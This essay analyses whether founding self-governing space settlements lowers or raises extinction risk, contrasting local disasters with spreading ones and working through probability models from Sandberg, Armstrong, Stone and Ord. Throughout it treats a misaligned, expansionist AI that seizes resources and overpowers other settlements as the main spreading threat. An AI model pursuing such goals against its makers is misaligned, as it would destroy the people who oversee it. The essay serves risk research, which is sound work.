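# Space settlement and the weakest-link risk from misaligned AI

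## The argument and where it came from

Space settlement means founding self-sustaining human communities away from Earth. Its supporters often recommend it as insurance against extinction, because an asteroid that ruined Earth would leave a city on Mars standing. Proponents of the weakest-link argument accept this for asteroids but not for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI that turned against its makers in one settlement might attack the others, so each new settlement would be one more place where a disaster for everyone could start.

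The argument uses a handful of terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential; the idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). A settlement is a self-sustaining community away from Earth that governs itself, though Earth counts as one too when settlements are numbered. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. It is expansionist if its goals lead it to take over resources beyond the place where it began. A society goes through its AI transition when it first builds AI able to outdo humans at nearly everything, including gaining power. With these terms the argument runs:

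1. Settlements govern themselves, so each decides which technologies to develop.
2. Each settlement may therefore build advanced AI of its own.
3. Each attempt has some chance of producing a misaligned, expansionist AI.
4. Such an AI can reach the other settlements and overpower them.
5. So the total risk of losing everything rises with the number of settlements.

Whether more settlements help or hurt depends on the kind of disaster. A local disaster destroys one settlement and leaves the others unharmed, so humanity continues as long as one settlement survives. A spreading disaster starts in one settlement and then destroys the rest, so the whole group is only as safe as its weakest link.

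### Mars colonies and griefers

In November 2012 Elon Musk was talking about taking colonists to Mars for around $500,000 each. Some commenters mocked the plan in *Al-Qahira, Ares, Auqakuh, Bahram* (2012), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter. People who worried about extinction took it more seriously, and their online discussions already contained most of the weakest-link argument. Even if cheap spaceflight arrived before advanced AI, a hostile AI built centuries later could still catch the settlers, however far they had gone, because machines can withstand higher accelerations, reach higher speeds and multiply faster before launching the next wave of ships. Having more settlements also makes it more likely that someone will build such an AI.

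A quick objection to that last step is that the chance of a bad AI depends on how many people work on AI, and moving a thousand engineers from California to Mars creates no new engineers. One answer is that new land supports more people in the long run, so settlements eventually mean more engineers. Another is that a single community on Earth is more likely to agree to go slowly than scattered groups with long journeys between them and no shared police. Such groups might even race, each hurrying to deploy an AI it presumes safe before a neighbour's dangerous one appears. The second answer is much stronger because it holds even if the total population never grows. It also explains why the argument has to begin from self-government, since a hundred towns under one effective authority would not count as a hundred settlements for this argument.

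A more general version of the argument came out of a 2015 exchange that was mostly about other things. George Dvorsky's *12 Ways Humanity Could Destroy The Entire Solar System* (2015), published on the website io9 on 10 April, described a series of possible accidents, starting with particle accelerators that release exotic matter. Dvorsky labelled the list wild speculation. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk then at Oxford, replied on his blog and asked the narrower question of which threats could endanger a civilisation spread over several planets or stars. He was thinking of the Fermi question, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. If the explanation is that civilisations destroy themselves, the cause must also destroy those that spread out early, which nuclear war or a plague on one planet would not do.

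Sandberg (2015), in *The end of the worlds*, began with plain explosions. If an event releases energy E in all directions, and a target can survive an energy e on each unit of area, the target is safe beyond the distance

r = √(E / 4πe).

An explosion's range grows only with the square root of its energy, so doubling the range takes four times the energy, and spanning the distance between stars takes something on the scale of a supernova. An explosion also does not follow people who flee. Self-sustaining processes are worse if they can cross space. Self-replicating machines could keep spreading and chase people who flee, whereas a black hole would stop after swallowing a planet. Sandberg also argued that the more an attacker knows about a target, the less energy it needs to do a given amount of harm. He therefore expected mindless threats to have shorter ranges than threats that are intelligent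 or designed by intelligent minds. He thought the threat most likely to destroy an interplanetary civilisation would replicate itself, spread through space and be drawn towards whatever tries to escape, and he put hostile AI in that class.

This is close to the fourth premise, though it came from someone who was not arguing about settlement. Sandberg did see a difficulty with hostile machines as an answer to the Fermi question, because the machines would then be the aliens and we should wonder why we cannot see them. The weakest-link argument avoids this difficulty because it requires only that such machines could one day exist and start from one of our own settlements.

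The science fiction writer Charles Stross then proposed possible culprits, whom he called griefers after the online game players who spoil the game for everyone else. Ryan Cooper described a method in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, written for the magazine The Week. Somebody builds a von Neumann probe, an automated spacecraft that can refuel, repair and copy itself. The probe travels to a suitable star and breaks up its planets to make a vast shell of solar-powered computers. This machine searches nearby stars for oxygen in an atmosphere or for artificial radio signals. When it finds life, it fires an array of lasers powered by the whole output of its star. The lasers have a range of hundreds of light-years and can destroy an Earth-sized planet in under an hour. A single civilisation could keep the galaxy sterile until the stars go out by launching one such probe.

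The economist Robin Hanson also wrote a response, which Sandberg lists at the foot of his post. There is reason to doubt that griefers could keep a galaxy quiet for so long. Eventually some line of probes would do better by stopping its watch and growing as fast as it could, and once it held a large enough volume of space, its rivals could hardly stop it. This counts against griefers as an explanation for an empty sky, but the growth would still threaten any settlement in its path.

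### The vulnerable universe

Stross's griefers were aliens, but ten years later, in June 2025, Jordan Stone, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, pointed out that they could just as well be human. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) repeats Stross's remark that "it only has to happen once" and applies it to human colonies. If one colony among many is enough to release the probes, the size and spread of a galactic civilisation, which usually protect it, may become a disadvantage.

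This went against much earlier enthusiasm for expansion, which many supporters wanted for more than escaping extinction. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* cites the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković's estimate that settling our local supercluster of galaxies could bring some 10^46 people into existence per century, and Bostrom's view that failing to do so would be tragic. The essay, which draws on work inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, questions whether those lives would be worth having. Stone worried that a civilisation on the way to such numbers would be unlikely to last, and did not address the value of the lives themselves.

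He sorted dangers by how far they reach. Volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and asteroid impacts threaten a civilisation on one planet, which can escape them by spreading beyond it. Flares from the home star or a nearby supernova threaten a civilisation around one or a few stars, which can escape them by spreading further. He was left with ten kinds of danger that a civilisation could not escape however far it spread. For each, he guessed the probability that it is real and the probability that, once started, it would end a galactic civilisation. The table gives five of the ten. Strange matter, in the last row, is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

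| Danger on Stone's list | Is it real? | Would it end a galactic civilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the figures in each row gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, the highest result on the list at 80 per cent, while vacuum decay gets 50 per cent. Stone presented the figures as his best guesses, and they should be used only for the ranking. He also supposed that he had named fewer than half of the dangers.

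The rest of Stone's case is that risk accumulates. Any event with a fixed chance above zero in each period becomes nearly certain over a long enough time, and it takes less time when more independent actors can cause it. Stone thought the actors' motives mattered little here, although he judged a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale the most likely. He concluded that a very demanding system of governance would have to be in place before the first interstellar colonists leave.

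Early in 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote about the problem and called it the "Vulnerable Universe hypothesis". The name echoes Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where a vulnerable world is roughly one in which some level of technology almost certainly brings devastation. In a sequel that February, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) credited the blogger with the name and traced the danger to actors who are powerful, who are spread through space in large numbers, and who have divergent values and act independently. He thought removing any one of these features would shrink the threat. He also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that settling more star systems "creates more and more opportunities for these to happen".

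In 2025 Stone held that destruction has the advantage over defence at the limits of technology, so a hostile superintelligence would beat a benevolent one even if the benevolent one had come first. By his 2026 post he expected the physics of space to favour the defender, though he could not say by how much. He no longer listed superintelligence separately among the four dangers that worried him most. It appeared as the pilot of self-replicating spacecraft, and he thought these might be easy to repel unless somebody released them into empty space and they had time to grow. His credence that dangers to a whole galaxy are real ran from 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". Stone's is the most developed statement of the general argument, and by 2026 he was less confident about the AI danger and relied more on physical dangers with no defence.

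### How a hostile AI differs from vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the clearest case of those dangers. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, explain that empty space may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway up a hill. If it dropped to a lower energy anywhere, a region of "true vacuum" would spread outward at nearly the speed of light and change the working laws of physics wherever it went. They surveyed 20 physics experts. *Vacuum Decay*, a summary of the results, gives an average credence of 46 per cent that our vacuum is metastable, but the experts fell into three groups, with credences of 10 per cent or less, 50 per cent, and 70 to 95 per cent. Even if the vacuum is metastable, it may not be possible for anybody to set off the decay, so Stone's 50 per cent estimate that the danger is real looks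 high if "real" means that a settlement could cause it.

In the case of AI, the dispute is over whether it would reach everyone. Few people who take this debate seriously deny that a settlement could build a dangerous AI. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), listed misaligned AI with vacuum collapse among the risks that would probably strike all planets if they struck one. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that an AI travelling as a signal needs a recipient as well as a sender, and that some groups will have settled far away precisely to be rid of Earth's civilisation, for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons. Such groups might never listen for the signal. This is a good reply if the AI spreads like a computer virus, but a much weaker one if the AI builds ships, because a ship can arrive without the settlers' cooperation.

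An AI can also be resisted, and other AIs can help. In an exchange under Stone's 2025 post, one participant suggested that a civilisation with its own superintelligence would have technology as mature as any attacker's. It could keep backups in many places and rebuild what it lost, so long as enough matter remained elsewhere under the same governance. Stone answered that he was not sure anything could be done against vacuum decay. He is surely right about that, since a backup is no use if the laws of physics change where it is kept. The suggestion has real force against an AI, but self-governing settlements may lack backups under one government unless they arrange to keep copies for each other.

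The threshold for starting a disaster also differs. *Destroying the universe* rates deliberately triggering vacuum decay as very unlikely with the resources of Earth or even the solar system. But the paper warns against a laissez-faire approach to space colonisation because, if it can be done at all, any sufficiently advanced civilisation could do it alone. Stone guesses that it would take at least the energy of a star. Nobody supposes that building an advanced AI takes that much, so the AI version of the argument applies to a handful of settlements around one sun, long before anyone could trigger vacuum decay.

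Finally, the two risks accumulate differently over time. A civilisation able to trigger vacuum decay remains able to do so century after century. A settlement may survive an AI transition, and if the transition goes well, the settlement gains a capable defender. Stone would object that creating any new superintelligence remains dangerous, however well the earlier ones turned out. He may be right, but that would be a standing risk rather than a transition, and its probability would have to be calculated differently.

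### What the argument has to assume

The argument requires each new settlement to add some risk of its own. The risks would be fully independent if a disaster at one settlement made a disaster at another neither more nor less likely, but the argument doesn't require that much. A new settlement only has to fail sometimes when the existing ones would have succeeded. If every settlement ran the same AI from the same makers, however, they might all succeed or all fail together, and a tenth settlement would add hardly any danger beyond that of the first.

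The argument also assumes that settlements will exist before advanced AI does, or at least before anyone has AI good enough to guard against later AIs. The early discussions of Musk's plans explicitly assumed that cheap spaceflight would come first. If Earth goes through its AI transition before anyone settles space, failure would leave nobody to settle it, and success would let settlers take a trustworthy AI with them. They might still build a worse one later, but they would not be making a first attempt without help.

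The argument also requires a failure to spread. The AI must have goals that extend beyond the place where it was created, a way to reach the other settlements, and the strength to defeat them. None of these is certain, so the argument uses a probability of spread, which may be high between two cities on Mars and low between two distant stars. If the AI's goals stop at its own planet, or neighbouring settlements defeat it, the disaster stays local, and having more settlements protects against local disasters.

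## Why spreading out protects against separate disasters

Suppose that each settlement has a probability p of being destroyed by a local disaster in any given century, and that these risks are independent. With n settlements, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is p^n. If p is 10 per cent, the risk of losing everyone is 10 per cent with one settlement, 1 per cent with two, and one in a million with six. Each settlement is still as vulnerable as before and can expect a fatal disaster about once in a thousand years, but the others will probably survive it.

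The formula also assumes that survivors resettle the ruins before the next century begins. If they never do, the settlements die off one at a time, and having six only delays the end. At a risk of 10 per cent per settlement per century, the chance of losing all six within 5,000 years is about 97 per cent without resettlement and about one in 20,000 with prompt resettlement.

Real resettlement would take time. Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* models a population that recovers slowly from repeated disasters. Smaller disasters can wipe it out while it is still growing back, which slightly raises the long-run risk but doesn't change the general pattern. Runs of bad luck are more dangerous than slow recovery. Ecologists have generally found that species do worse when bad years come together, because a bad spell can outlast the recovery.

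*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, uses this reasoning to defend Musk's plans for Mars against an editorial in The Economist that dismissed worries about extinction as "claptrap". The post cautiously claims that a second world at least halves the risk from disasters that can destroy only one. This is true whenever p is below a half, and at 10 per cent the second world cuts the risk tenfold. Distance helps too, because a spacecraft is a natural quarantine and weapons would have to cross interplanetary space. Survivors on one world could also send relief to the other.

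A refuge can also protect against dangers nobody has thought of. A vaccine stockpile helps only against diseases, but a distant town might survive a disaster that no one on Earth had prepared for. This matters because people introduce new dangers much faster than nature does. A century before the post appeared, there were no nuclear weapons or designer pathogens.

Readers of the post objected that Earth would be a better place to live than Mars even after a nuclear war and a pandemic, and that nobody has built a self-supporting colony in Antarctica. These are good reasons to doubt that Mars will be a useful refuge soon, but they do not affect the arithmetic, which assumes settlements that can already sustain themselves.

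### How slowly the number can grow

If the chance of losing all six settlements is one in a million per century, they would last about a hundred million years on average. But any fixed number of settlements eventually fails. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) works out how fast the number has to grow to avoid this. The paper is about anything that can store copies of itself in different places, and the same mathematics applies to settlements.

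Let n(t) be the number of settlements in century t. The chance of surviving every century is the product

P = (1 − p^n(1)) × (1 − p^n(2)) × (1 − p^n(3)) × …

As long as there is always at least one settlement, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum of all the risks, p^n(1) + p^n(2) + p^n(3) + …, is finite. If n never changes, every century adds the same amount, the sum grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Now let the number of settlements grow as c·ln t, where ln is the natural logarithm and c sets the pace. The risk in century t becomes

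p^(c·ln t) = 1 / t^k, where k = c·ln(1/p).

A sum of terms 1/t^k is finite when k is greater than 1. So humanity has a lasting chance of survival if

c > 1 / ln(1/p).

The logarithm starts at zero, but there must be at least one settlement in each of the first few centuries. Adding a constant to n(t) ensures this without changing the result.

With p at 10 per cent, c has to be more than about 0.43. Adding one settlement each time civilisation becomes ten times older is slightly too slow, but adding two is more than enough. Suppose there is one settlement in the first century, three by the tenth, five by the hundredth and thirteen by the millionth, with the rest added steadily in between. If the risks are independent and p never rises, the chance of surviving forever is better than 84 per cent. Most of the remaining risk falls in the first century, when there is only one settlement.

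Reaching thirteen settlements after a hundred million years would require only very slow expansion, although the settlers would also have to keep replacing the ones they lost. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the speed of light would let the number of copies grow as fast as the cube of the elapsed time. Surviving "forever" does have physical limits, since the expansion of the universe will eventually put new material out of reach and matter itself may not be stable. Still, long survival requires only a slowly growing number of settlements, even if each one remains quite dangerous.

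Making each settlement safer over time also helps. If p falls in proportion to 1/t, a single settlement still fails eventually, because the sum of the risks is infinite. Two independent settlements may survive indefinitely, because the risk of losing both falls as 1/t², which has a finite sum. If p falls fast enough, even one settlement may survive indefinitely.

### Butterflies and safe cities

Some species of butterfly live in small groups in separate meadows, and a storm or a plant disease can easily wipe out a group. The species survives because the wind occasionally carries a butterfly to an empty meadow, where it starts a new group. Toby Newberry uses this example in *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, where "x-risk" means existential risk and "modularity" means dividing a civilisation into parts that are unlikely to fail together. For the civilisation to survive, the parts must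 also resettle one another faster than they collapse.

Newberry also describes a birth-death model from *Grand Futures*, an unfinished book by Sandberg. In this model, new civilisations appear at one rate, existing ones die at another, and survivors resettle the dead areas. Under fairly reasonable assumptions about these rates, the overall risk falls low enough that humanity can expect to survive far into the era of shining stars, even if individual civilisations are not especially safe.

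In the simplest textbook version, each settlement founds new ones at rate b and dies at rate d, with b greater than d and plenty of room to expand. Starting with n settlements, the chance that they all die out is (d/b)^n. If settlements are founded twice as fast as they die, the chance of lasting survival is 50 per cent starting with one settlement and more than 98 per cent starting with six. Sandberg's model, like this one, assumes that the risks are fully independent.

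Complete isolation would make the risks independent but would also prevent resettlement. In around 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have separated it into regions that can no longer affect one another. Disasters could not spread between these regions, but nobody could cross between them to rebuild. Ord made this point in an endnote to *The Precipice*. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when settlements need protection from a hostile AI, because a route that lets rescuers through may also let the AI through. The case for dispersal is therefore strongest when people can move easily between settlements but disasters cannot.

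All of this could be done on Earth. Newberry suggests picking a particular danger and imagining a city that would survive it. A city built to survive pandemics would admit few people and goods, and might earn its income from software. A city built to survive nuclear war would need food that did not depend on sunlight, and good enough relations with its neighbours that nobody aimed a missile at it. Many cities could each prepare for a different disaster, and only some of their plans would have to work. Newberry thinks that settling space in the near future is unlikely to be a cost-effective way to reduce existential risk, and knew of no one who had calculated how much safety a specific Martian plan would provide.

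When Newberry tried the same exercise for AI, he came up with only two ideas, sending people away too fast to catch or hiding them, and neither looked promising. A strict border can keep out a virus, and an underground farm can feed people when sunlight is blocked, but it is hard to name an equivalent protection against an AI that can study the city's defences and change its plan.

### Which disasters settlements would share

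In *The Precipice*, Ord accepted the statistical case for dispersal but thought it "only applies to risks that are statistically independent". He expected the risks from disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values to be partly correlated, so trouble on one planet would make trouble on others somewhat more likely. He described the risk from unaligned AI as "almost completely correlated". He concluded that settling space would help with the independent risks but would not make humanity secure, so people would still have to work on reducing existential risk directly.

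The word "only" is too strong. If risks are partly correlated, dispersal gives less protection, but it usually still gives some. A second planet would be worth having against a worldwide tyranny even if tyranny sometimes spread between planets. Sandberg and Armstrong give a simple example in which a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate, while the rest face independent risks. With n settlements, the chance of losing everything is then

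p^(1 + (1 − r)n).

If five of ten settlements share a fate, those five count as one and the other five count separately, so the exponent is 6 and the ten are as safe as six independent settlements. Even if correlation meant squaring the number of settlements to get the same protection, that number would still need to grow only very slowly.

This works because some settlements lie outside the shared group. Adding settlements does not reduce the risk of a disaster that strikes all of them at once. Suppose such a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each century, on top of the 10 per cent local risk. The chance of losing every settlement in a century is then about 0.2 per cent with three settlements, and about 0.1 per cent with either six or sixty. Sandberg and Armstrong expected common risks to make up most of the risk in practice once there were enough copies. If the chance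 of a common disaster never falls towards zero, no number of copies can make indefinite survival possible.

Some risks shared by all settlements come from the system for replacing lost ones. If one shipyard builds all the ships, its loss could leave no way to resettle destroyed settlements. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* proposes having several independent systems for finding and replacing lost copies. For settlements, this would mean that more than one could build ships and found colonies. Having several shipbuilders would protect well against an accident at one shipyard, but it would do little against an AI that attacked the settlements as well as the shipyards.

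How much protection dispersal offers therefore depends on what connects the settlements:

| Disaster | What could carry it | How far settlements share the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Nothing, unless someone steers the asteroid | Hardly at all |
| Pandemic | Travellers and cargo | Partly, though a long voyage can act as quarantine |
| War | Weapons and alliances | Partly, and more if the warring sides have territory in several settlements |
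| Tyranny | Conquest and ideas | Partly, since ideas can travel by radio |
| Misaligned, expansionist AI | Signals and ships | Almost completely, on Ord's view |

These categories are rough, and human intentions can move a disaster from one row to another. An asteroid that arrives by chance threatens one planet. But people could also use technology for deflecting asteroids to aim them at other people, a danger that the philosopher David Thorstad discusses in *High risk, low reward*. Multiple asteroids aimed deliberately would belong in the same row as war.

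Pandemics are the most disputed case. Newberry expects modularity to be at least somewhat effective against both natural and engineered ones. A natural disease has to survive the journey in a traveller or cargo, and a journey of months gives the crew time to fall ill before they arrive. Someone engineering a disease could design it to stay hidden for longer, or send it to every settlement. Spreading out should therefore work much better against natural pandemics than against deliberate attacks.

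AI comes last because it could combine the advantages of the other threats and keep trying after a failure. But Ord's "almost completely" is a judgement about how often an AI disaster would spread, and he gave no calculation for it in the passage. *The goodness of being multi-planetary* agrees that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to leave one world alone, but suggests that spreading out would still give people more time to respond. That time would only postpone the loss unless the settlers could use it to build defences or disappear.

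### Settlement and the time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that begins when a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and ends when it learns to control that power. In the version Thorstad examines, existential risk stays high for several centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to travel into space to survive. Thorstad doubts that settling space would end the dangerous period.

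His interest in the question comes from a puzzle about the value of preventing extinction. Suppose existential risk is 20 per cent in every century and all centuries are equally good. The expected value of the whole future is then only four times that of one century. Saving humanity this century gains relatively little, because humanity will probably be lost soon afterwards. People who think that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value must therefore also think that the risk will fall later.

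The drop in risk also has to be soon and large. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 per cent per century, the reduction is worth about 160 centuries of human life. If the risk drops only to 1 per cent, it is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perils last fifty centuries, it is worth about a tenth of a century even if the risk then drops to 0.01 per cent, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long.

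Settlement looks like a possible cause of the drop, and Thorstad agrees that it could greatly reduce natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. But people who fear for the coming century mostly worry about human-made risks. Ord estimated the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and the total existential risk at one in six. Removing every natural risk would therefore lower the total from about 16.67 per cent to 16.66 per cent. *The goodness of being multi-planetary* gives a similar upper estimate for natural risk, around one in a million per year.

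Settling space might also protect against some human-made dangers, such as climate change. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at one in a thousand over the next century, so removing it would not change the total much either. Most of his total came from other human-made risks, the largest of which was misaligned AI. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth and then be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He is almost as doubtful that someone who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to get it to another planet in the solar system.

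Thorstad allows that much wider dispersal might work. If nothing can travel faster than light, people spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster coming from another star. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has made this case for interstellar settlement. Thorstad replies that spreading so far would take many millennia, and his puzzle can be solved only if the dangerous period ends much sooner.

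This is convincing for the first colonies on Mars. An AI that controlled Earth could use the whole planet's industry against a few towns that might still depend on imported parts. But Thorstad offers no estimate of how often an AI would reach larger and better defended settlements, and *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that only a minority of settlements would have to survive. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage the other risks.

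Thorstad argues that settlement would not reduce the largest risks quickly enough. This could be true even if every new settlement made humanity a little safer, so his conclusion is compatible with the p^n calculation for local disasters. The weakest-link argument requires the stronger claim that a new settlement can add more risk of a spreading disaster than it removes through dispersal.

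## How more settlements raise the risk of a disaster that spreads

Local disasters end humanity only if they strike every settlement in the same century. A spreading disaster has to start only once. Let g be the chance that a given settlement starts one in a given century. If the settlements' chances are independent, the probability that nobody starts one is (1 − g)^n, so the chance of losing everyone is

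1 − (1 − g)^n.

Suppose each settlement independently has a one in a thousand chance per century of starting a disaster that spreads. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent per century with ten settlements and about 9.5 per cent with a hundred. As long as this combined risk is small, it is close to the number of settlements times the risk from each.

The same formula had already appeared in work on a single planet. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counted the people, groups and states able to end a civilisation, gave each the same small annual chance of doing so, and assumed that the first attempt would succeed. With E such actors and an annual chance P for each, a civilisation has even odds of lasting about 0.7/(E × P) years. For a rough estimate of E, Sotos searched a medical research database and found about 180,000 people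 who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If all of them could end civilisation, it would have at least even odds of lasting another century only if each person's annual chance of ending it were no more than about one in 26 million.

Sotos did not apply the formula to several planets at once. He recommended a separate calculation for each, because a single calculation would assume that one attack wipes out all of them, which he called "an unnecessarily stringent requirement". He is right for most weapons, and the planets' separate risks then belong in the p^n for local disasters. According to the weakest-link argument, however, a misaligned, expansionist AI would meet the requirement.

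The estimated risk also depends on who counts as an actor. By Sotos's method, a planet with twice as many biologists is twice as dangerous. Toby Ord was inclined to disagree in a comment of 18 June 2025 under Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. He thought a well-governed star system need not be as weak as its most irresponsible citizen, although a galaxy might be as weak as its most irresponsible star system. Doubling a system's population might therefore add little risk, while doubling the number of independent governments might double it. Ord's way of counting seems better for technologies a government can monitor, and Sotos's for anything one person could make at home. If advanced AI ever became that easy to build, even a single crowded planet would face the weakest-link risk.

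### Ord's model

In a second comment, posted four minutes later, Ord put local and spreading disasters into one model. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one in a million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. Both chances are constant and independent, and if any planet survives a century, its people can restore the others. The chance of losing everyone in a century is then

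1 − (1 − p^n)(1 − g)^n, or roughly p^n + ng.

Ord gave the totals for one, two, six and a million planets. The formula supplies the others:

| Planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 100 | Negligible | 0.01% | 0.01% |
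| 10,000 | Negligible | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Negligible | 63% | 63% |

The total risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. Each planet after the sixth adds more risk than it removes.

As the number of planets grows, the risk falls much faster than it later rises. A hundred planets are about as safe as four, and ten thousand are about as safe as two. The total doesn't return to the 10 per cent that a single planet faces until there are around 105,000 planets. With these numbers, the model is no argument against a city on Mars, or against the first thousand cities anywhere. Ord called the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary. He offered it to show how easily risk can fall and then rise as settlement proceeds.

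People who consider only one of the two kinds of disaster can reach opposite conclusions. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper about looking for advanced aliens, argues that threats to a spacefaring species decrease with its size, because expansion can continue even if colonies occasionally extinguish themselves (the p^n part of the model). *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which considers how a civilisation might escape a dying star, concludes that the risk of conflict between the old home and the new one would grow with time and with each split (the ng part), and would outweigh the astronomical danger that prompted the move. In Ord's model, adding planets reduces the total risk at first, as the 2014 paper argues, but eventually increases it, which fits the 2026 paper's conclusion.

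*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* also recommends that a migrating civilisation leave all together, though perhaps in many separate craft. Every craft would then have to fail for the civilisation to end, and only one government might start a war. Ord's model uses the same n for the number of places (in p^n) and the number of independent actors able to start a spreading disaster (in ng), because each of his planets is both a backup and a possible source of such a disaster.

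### Finding the safest number

Adding a settlement to n existing ones reduces the chance that all fail separately by p^n(1 − p), from p^n to p^(n+1), but adds about g to the chance of a spreading disaster. With Ord's numbers, the sixth planet removes nine in a million of risk and adds one in a million. The seventh removes 0.9 in a million and adds one in a million, so it slightly increases the total risk.

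Calculus gives a general formula. The slope of p^n + ng is

p^n·ln p + g.

Since p is below one, ln p is negative, and the slope is zero when p^n = g/(−ln p). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the safest number,

n* = ln(−ln p / g) / (−ln p).

For p = 10 per cent and g = one in a million, this is about 6.4 settlements. Six is marginally safer than seven, with a total risk of 7.0 rather than 7.1 in a million.

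The safest number of settlements, n*, changes slowly with g because it depends on the logarithm of g. When p is 10 per cent, making every settlement ten times less likely to start a spreading disaster raises n* by exactly one. The examples below keep p at 10 per cent and use illustrative values of g, which are not estimates by Ord or anyone else.

| g per century | Safest number | Total risk at that number | Total risk with 100 settlements |
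|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 19% | More than 99.99% |
| 1% | 2 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| One in a million | 6 | 7 in a million | 0.01% |
| One in a billion | 9 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |

The safest number of settlements is below ten even when g is one in a billion, but exceeding it adds much less risk when g is small. A hundred settlements would probably all be lost within a century if g were 1 per cent, but they would be far safer than Earth alone if g were one in a billion. In that second case, a civilisation that wanted a hundred settlements for other reasons could accept the extra risk.

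The table also shows how large g has to be before even a second settlement is a mistake. Comparing the exact totals for one and two settlements, the second makes humanity safer whenever

g < p / (1 + p).

At p = 10 per cent, the limit is about 9.1 per cent, so the weakest-link argument counts against the first colony only if the colony is nearly as likely to start a disaster for everyone as Earth is to suffer one of its own.

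The bar seems very high because it depends on Ord's arbitrary 10 per cent. Only local disasters count towards p, and the best-known ones are natural disasters, whose risk Ord put at one in ten thousand over the next century. With p that low, a second settlement would increase the total risk if its own g exceeded about one in ten thousand. Anyone who gives a new society a 1 per cent chance of building an AI that destroys everyone should then expect the colony to do more harm than good, at least for that century. Local disasters caused by people, such as a war confined to Earth, would raise p and strengthen the case for the colony. If Earth's local risk is p₁ and the colony's is p₂, the colony reduces the total risk by at most p₁(1 − p₂), so a colony that would probably fail anyway offers little protection.

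Delay reduces the benefit further. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) works through an example in which Earth has a 1 per cent chance of losing its population within a century. A colony that was already self-sufficient, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving Earth's loss, would reduce the risk of losing everyone by 0.9 percentage points. If the colony needs thirty years to become independent, the reduction is only 0.63 points. The paper says that any catastrophe risk the colony creates must be subtracted from this figure. In this example, a colony that added more than 0.63 points of risk over the century would leave humanity worse off. A colony might also be able to build dangerous AI while it still depended on Earth for spare parts, and so create risk before it provided any protection.

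Nobody has good estimates of the formula's inputs. In 2026, Stone took up Ord's result and agreed that there is an optimal number of independent colonies, but did not name one. He thought it would depend on how large an advantage defence has in space, how fast values drift apart in isolated colonies, and which galaxy-wide dangers turn out to be real. People would have to keep revising the number as they learned more. Since a colony is much easier to found than to close, it seems sensible to start with fewer colonies than any such number and work up to it.

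### Why slow growth no longer secures survival

A slowly growing number of settlements gives humanity a lasting chance of surviving local disasters. Sandberg and Armstrong extended this to partly correlated risks, assuming that the total risk tends to zero as the number of backup copies increases. They recognised that this assumption could fail if the risk depended on the number itself, for example if a large collection of backups became a tempting target for terrorists. The assumption also fails for disasters that spread, because the total risk eventually rises with the number of settlements.

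With n(t) settlements in century t and a constant g, the chance of never having a spreading disaster is

(1 − g)^(n(1) + n(2) + n(3) + …).

The exponent is the number of centuries each settlement exists, added up over all settlements. It grows without limit, so the chance of avoiding a spreading disaster forever is zero. Equivalently, the sum of the risks n(t)·g is infinite. This is true however slowly the settlements multiply, and even if there is only ever one.

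The earlier growth schedule, which reached thirteen settlements by the millionth century, gave a better than 84 per cent chance of surviving local disasters forever. If we add Ord's one in a million chance of a spreading disaster, the chance of avoiding one is a little under 40 per cent for the first 100,000 centuries, or ten million years, and less than one in 100,000 for the first million centuries. Survival could still last for millions of years, but the chance that it lasts forever falls to zero.

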